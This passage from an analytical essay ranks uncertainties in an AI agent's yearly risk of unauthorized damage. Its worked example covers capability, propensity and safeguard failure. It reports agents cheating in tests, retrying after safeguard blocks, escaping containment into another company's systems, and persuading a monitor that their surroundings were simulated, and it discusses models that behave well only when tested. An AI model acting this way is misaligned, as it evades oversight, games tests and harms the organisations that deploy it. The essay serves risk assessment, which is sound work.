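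The analyst can be 95% confident in all ten intervals at once by using a 99.5% interval for each. The chance that at least one misses is then at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. For a clean test record, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 5.3/n. This increase is small compared with the uncertainty about deployment, which no confidence level covers. Expert intervals need particular care because an expert who gives limits with 80% confidence expects to be wrong one time in five. Any report of a baseline bound built from such evidence should state the confidence level next to it.

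### Other ways to choose what to learn

Two existing methods address the same question as pinching but don't use bounds. One is conditional trees, which the Forecasting Research Institute developed to find events that would change people's estimates of AI risk. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the institute's study took place between May 2022 and October 2023, and its ultimate question was whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

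The institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The interviews produced 75 questions about earlier events whose answers would significantly change the participants' views. Eight superforecasters then estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 conditional on the answers, which showed how informative each question was.

For example, a forecaster might put the risk at 10% overall, at 30% if a certain event happens by 2030, and at 5% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent if the event has a 20% chance. Learning whether it happens would move the estimate by 20 percentage points if it does and 5 if it doesn't, or 8 on average. An event that is almost certain to happen would score close to zero, because learning that it had happened would hardly change the estimate.

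The average conditional-trees question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as the popular AI questions the institute took from two forecasting platforms. This is encouraging, but the result comes from only eight forecasters, and the scores depend on how they expect to react to news. Conditional trees don't require a formula for the risk, which helps when people dispute how a catastrophe would happen. But they measure how far a single probability would move, whereas pinching measures how much a range would narrow.

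*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) adapts value of information to global catastrophic risks (GCRs). To avoid putting a price on human lives, it asks how much a decision-maker could spend on research before research and action together reduced risk less per dollar than action alone.

Barrett's example covers asteroids, hard-to-detect dark comets, and nuclear war. The decision-maker can track and redirect asteroids for $7.5 billion or stockpile a year's food for everyone for $1.8 trillion. When the analysis includes nuclear war, stockpiling has an 80% chance of being the more cost-effective choice, and perfect information is worth $2 billion. When it leaves out nuclear war, tracking is almost certainly more cost-effective, and perfect information is worth $400 million. Barrett lists AI among possible future risks but doesn't include it in the example.

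Barrett's ranges can also be used for pinching. The annual probability of nuclear war runs from 0 to 0.001, while the ranges for comets and asteroids are far narrower. Nuclear war accounts for about 97% of the width of the total, so it would rank first. However, pinching the current risk leaves out the uncertainty about how well food stockpiles would work, which could decide which measure to buy. To include it, the analyst would have to compute a bound on the risk that remains after each measure and pinch the inputs to that bound.

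## A worked ranking of AI uncertainties

Suppose a company lets an AI agent work on its computers for a year. The company wants to know how likely the agent is to do serious unauthorized damage, such as wiping a customer database, and which uncertainty about that risk to study first. All the bounds below are invented to illustrate the procedure.

### The formula and its inputs

The model multiplies three probabilities, each defined for the situation that the previous one describes:

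yearly risk = C × A × D

| Input | Meaning | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| C | The agent has the skill and access to do the damage | [0.2, 0.8] |
| A | It attempts the damage at least once in the year, given that it can | [0.001, 0.1] |
| D | The safeguards fail to stop it, given that it tries | [0.05, 0.3] |

C is a capability input and A is a propensity input. We can read C as the share of similar deployments in which the agent could do the damage, because tools and permissions differ between companies. If C instead described a single agent that either can or can't do the damage, a conclusive test would put C at 0 or 1, both outside the stated bounds.

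A depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, attempted to cheat in 7.8% of cybersecurity test runs. Cheating meant any out-of-scope or prohibited action that served the task. At that rate, the chance of at least one attempt in 50 runs is 98%. An upper limit of 0.1 for a whole year is plausible only if A counts just attempts at serious damage.

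A also depends on how much the company uses the agent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the conversion for an agent that takes T steps, each with a probability h of a harmful action. The same formula works for tasks:

A = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

Suppose the agent does 10,000 tasks a year in which it could do the damage. The limits on A then correspond to one attempt in about 10 million such tasks and one in about 95,000.

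D has to cover everything the agent tries after the first block. Anthropic replayed the transcript of a real incident through one of its safeguards, which would have denied 66% of the actions taken by the model, Claude Mythos 5. In a few further experiments, the model often responded to a block by trying something similar. The share of individual actions that get through is therefore a poor estimate of D.

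### The ranking

Raising any of the three inputs raises the risk, so the endpoint rule applies. The baseline bound runs from 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00001 to 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.024. In the table, "range" is the lowest and highest reduction over every target the bounds allow. "Log share" is the input's share of the width on a logarithmic scale.

| Input pinched to its midpoint | Risk | Reduction | Range | Log share |
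|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | [0.00001, 0.024] | – | – | – |
| C = 0.5 | [0.00003, 0.015] | 38% | 0.1–75% | 18% |
| A = 0.0505 | [0.0005, 0.012] | 52% | 4–99% | 59% |
| D = 0.175 | [0.00004, 0.014] | 42% | 0.2–83% | 23% |

A ranks first at the midpoints, but the ranking isn't secure because the three ranges overlap almost completely. If a study put A at 0.08, A's score would be 23%, well below the midpoint scores of the other two. A's score stays above D's midpoint score only if the study puts A below about 0.061.

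The midpoint is also an odd choice for A, whose upper limit is 100 times its lower limit, because it is about 50 times the lower limit but only half the upper one. Pinching A to 0.01, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, would remove 90% of the width. A also ranks far ahead by log shares, which don't depend on the target, but log shares don't show whether the risk stays below a fixed level.

### Checking the ranking against a tolerance limit

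Suppose the company's tolerance limit is 0.002, or one chance in 500 a year. The baseline bound extends to 12 times that, so the evidence doesn't yet show whether the agent is acceptable.

Research on C alone can't show that the risk is at most 0.002. Even if C were 0.2, the lowest value allowed, the risk could be as high as 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006. Research on D alone can't either, since the lowest value of D leaves an upper limit of 0.004. Research on A alone would have to show that A is at most 0.0083, so that 0.8 × A × 0.3 ≤ 0.002. Research on C and D together could also be enough if it showed that their product is at most 0.02, for example with C at 0.3 and D at 0.06.

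The company can't tell from A's interval whether a study would be unlikely to find A at or below 0.0083 or would have a nearly even chance of doing so. Those values make up 7% of the interval on an ordinary scale and 46% on a logarithmic one, and the interval doesn't specify which scale to use.

Learning the value of any one input could not show that the agent is unacceptable. With A at 0.1, the risk could still be as low as 0.001, and the lower bounds for C and D are even further below the 0.002 limit. Showing that the risk exceeds the limit would require unfavorable values for A and for at least one of C and D.

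### What it would take to learn A

With 10,000 tasks a year, an A of 0.0083 corresponds to one attempt in about 1.2 million tasks. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 3.6 million trials without an attempt, or 360 years' worth of the agent's tasks, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on A from the trials | Upper limit on risk | Reduction |
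|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.63 | 0.024 | 0% |
| 284,000 | 0.10 | 0.024 | 0% |
| 1 million | 0.030 | 0.0071 | 71% |
| 3.6 million | 0.0083 | 0.0020 | 92% |

The first 284,000 trials don't narrow the range for A, because they only confirm the upper limit of 0.1 that the analyst started with. That limit must therefore rest on other evidence. An analyst with only 30,000 clean trials would have to use an upper limit of 0.63 for A, which would put the upper limit on the risk at 0.15.

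The large study could also record an attempt even if A is low enough to meet the tolerance limit. If A is 0.001, the lowest value the bounds allow, the agent has a 30% chance of making at least one attempt in 3.6 million trials. If A is 0.004, the chance is 76%. After one attempt, the company would need about 5.7 million trials in total to support the same claim.

OpenAI has come closest to testing on this scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with earlier models, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehavior. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments and put their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior at about 0.003%, which is 36 times the rate the company needs to rule out. Most of the conversations were chats. They had roughly 120,000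 records for agents that write code, and even if a sample of that size showed no misbehavior, A could still be 0.22.

The trials must also be representative. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a coding assistant has an even chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned one sabotages 1% of tasks. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant recognizes every test and behaves well on it, it passes as reliably as an aligned one, so the odds stay even.

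Simulated deployments were much harder to tell from real use, but most of their estimates were still only within a factor of two to five of the rate observed after release. The worst estimate for the newest model was 21 times too low. Allowing for a fivefold error would raise the company's requirement to 18 million trials.

### Ways to need fewer trials

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates when a clean benchmark result stops being informative. With at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't double the odds that a model has half a given harm rate rather than the full rate if the full rate is below 1.4 in 100,000. The rate in our example is 17 times lower than that threshold. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends finding tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

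One way to do this is to concentrate testing on the situations most likely to provoke an attempt. If these make up one task in 1,000 and the agent never attempts the damage anywhere else, about 3,600 clean trials of those situations are as informative as 3.6 million ordinary ones. If they make up one task in 100, it would take about 36,000 clean trials. The company would have to know this share, which is hard to find out. Anthropic built tests around an impossible task with unclear permissions and reported that it didn't know how often such conditions arise in real use.

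Another way is to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each query is to produce a harmful response, then project how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. This could make A practical to study, but the result would be a forecast that depends on the trend continuing, so it would not justify a firm upper limit on A.

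### Studying the safeguards first

Testers can study D without waiting for the agent to misbehave. They can instruct it to attempt the damage in a sealed copy of the company's systems and count how often the safeguards fail. If the failure rate is about 7.5%, a little over 400 staged attempts would narrow D to roughly [0.05, 0.1]. This would reduce the upper limit of the risk to 0.008 and remove 67% of the width. Getting the same narrowing by studying A would take about 880,000 clean trials.

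The risk could still be four times the tolerance limit, so the company couldn't approve the agent on this result alone. But the result, which takes only a few hundred staged attempts, would reduce the number of trials needed in the next study. With D at most 0.1, the agent is acceptable if A is at most 0.025, and showing that takes about 1.2 million clean trials instead of 3.6 million.

The study of D is therefore the better one to fund first, although A ranks first both at the midpoints and by log share. This choice depends on the safeguards turning out to be fairly good. The study would remove 33% of the width if D were in [0.15, 0.2], but almost nothing if D were in [0.25, 0.3].

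After a bad result, the company would probably do better to improve the safeguards than to continue research. If the safeguards failed in at most 2.5% of cases, the risk would be at most 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.002, whatever the true values of C and A within their bounds. The company could support that 2.5% limit with 95% confidence if the safeguards stopped all of about 120 staged attempts, as long as the attempts resembled what the agent would try on its own.

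### When the inputs depend on one another

A more capable agent may also be better at getting past safeguards. Multiplying the three probabilities is still correct, but the scores assume that learning C reveals nothing about D.

Suppose instead that D rises steadily with C, from 0.05 when C is 0.2 to 0.3 when C is 0.8. The baseline bound stays the same, because the two lowest values still occur together and so do the two highest. Pinching C to 0.5 now also fixes D at 0.175, which narrows the risk to [0.00009, 0.009]. C's score rises from 38% to 64%, and D's also rises to 64%, while A's stays at 52%. Because of this link, a finding that C is at most 0.26 would now be enough to approve the agent.

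This kind of dependence is central to the model in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026). The paper models incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. It divides such an incident into five steps, from taking a forbidden shortcut to avoiding detection, and multiplies their probabilities. The agent's capability affects four of the five steps. In a simulation with weak controls, capability had the strongest correlation with incidents, at 0.088, followed by weak monitoring at 0.034. All the inputs are assumptions, so capability may not matter most in practice, but the result shows how an input that ranks last when it appears in one factor can rank first when it affects several.

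The analyst can handle such links by making the common cause an input, writing C and D as functions of it, and pinching that input. If nobody knows how C and D are linked, the original baseline is still safe because it allows every combination, but it may be too wide. If D fell steadily as C rose, perhaps because companies guard their strongest agents most carefully, the true bound would be [0.00004, 0.009].

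A link between A and D is harder to handle, because the reasoning that leads an agent to attempt something harmful may also mislead the system watching it. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would probably have missed the most serious of the incidents it studied, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Staged attempts in which the agent follows orders wouldn't contain such arguments, so they could make D look too low. If they provided no information about the agent's own attempts, D could be as high as 1 and the risk as high as 0.08. Replaying the agent's reasoning from real incidents would make the staged attempts more realistic.

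### Damage the formula leaves out

Pinching can only rank inputs that are in the formula. The agent could also do serious damage without attempting to, for instance by deleting files it had mistaken for copies.

A list of pathways can easily miss one, as recent incidents show. In Scientific American, Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Center, points out that test agents reached outside systems in different ways. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta accidentally connected theirs to the internet, and the UK AI Security Institute did so deliberately. A model with "the agent escapes" as a required step would have covered only the OpenAI case. Anthropic also acknowledges that its pre-release tests hadn't anticipated its own incidents.

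The analyst can add a term, U, for the probability that serious damage happens only in some other way. If U lies in [0, 0.01], the baseline bound becomes [0.00001, 0.034] and A's midpoint score falls from 52% to 36%. More importantly, no finding about C, A or D could show that the risk is below 0.002, because U alone could exceed it. Even if the upper limit for U were 0.001, A would have to be at most 0.0042 to meet that threshold, and the number of clean trials needed would double to about 7.2 million.

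Justifying a limit for U is much harder than adding the term. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares AI alignment with aircraft design and finds that alignment lacks base rates, stable systems and a manageable list of possible failures. Any upper limit on U is therefore largely a judgment. The company can improve that judgment by recording near misses that don't fit the formula. It can also reduce U without knowing the pathways, by using protections that work against many of them. Martin names a lack of monitoring as the failure common to the incidents.

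### Bounds that go out of date

A trial of one version of an agent may be weak evidence about the next. Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents in a simulation and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The rate has not fallen steadily from older to newer models, since the older Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 21%. Anthropic warns that the simulation probably exaggerates all the rates, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance. Limits on A from any one of these models would have been wrong for some of the others.

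A bound can go out of date even if the version stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more within a single deployment than between deployments, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

The analyst should therefore record the version, conditions and date with each bound, and recompute the ranking when any of them changes. It also helps to rely as little as possible on inputs that change quickly, such as C in this example, since capabilities are growing fast. Setting C to 1 assumes that the agent can always do the damage, so no improvement in its skills can make that value too low. This raises the upper limit of the risk only from 0.024 to 0.030, and the number of clean trials needed from 3.6 million to 4.5 million. The company can then stop spending money on C.

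A and D still need regular checks, because a more skilled agent may behave differently or find new ways around the safeguards. Changes in use can also raise the upper bound on risk, even if the agent and its safeguards stay the same. If the company doubled the agent's workload to 20,000 relevant tasks a year, 3.6 million clean trials would only show that A is at most 0.017. The risk could then be as high as 0.004, twice the tolerance limit.
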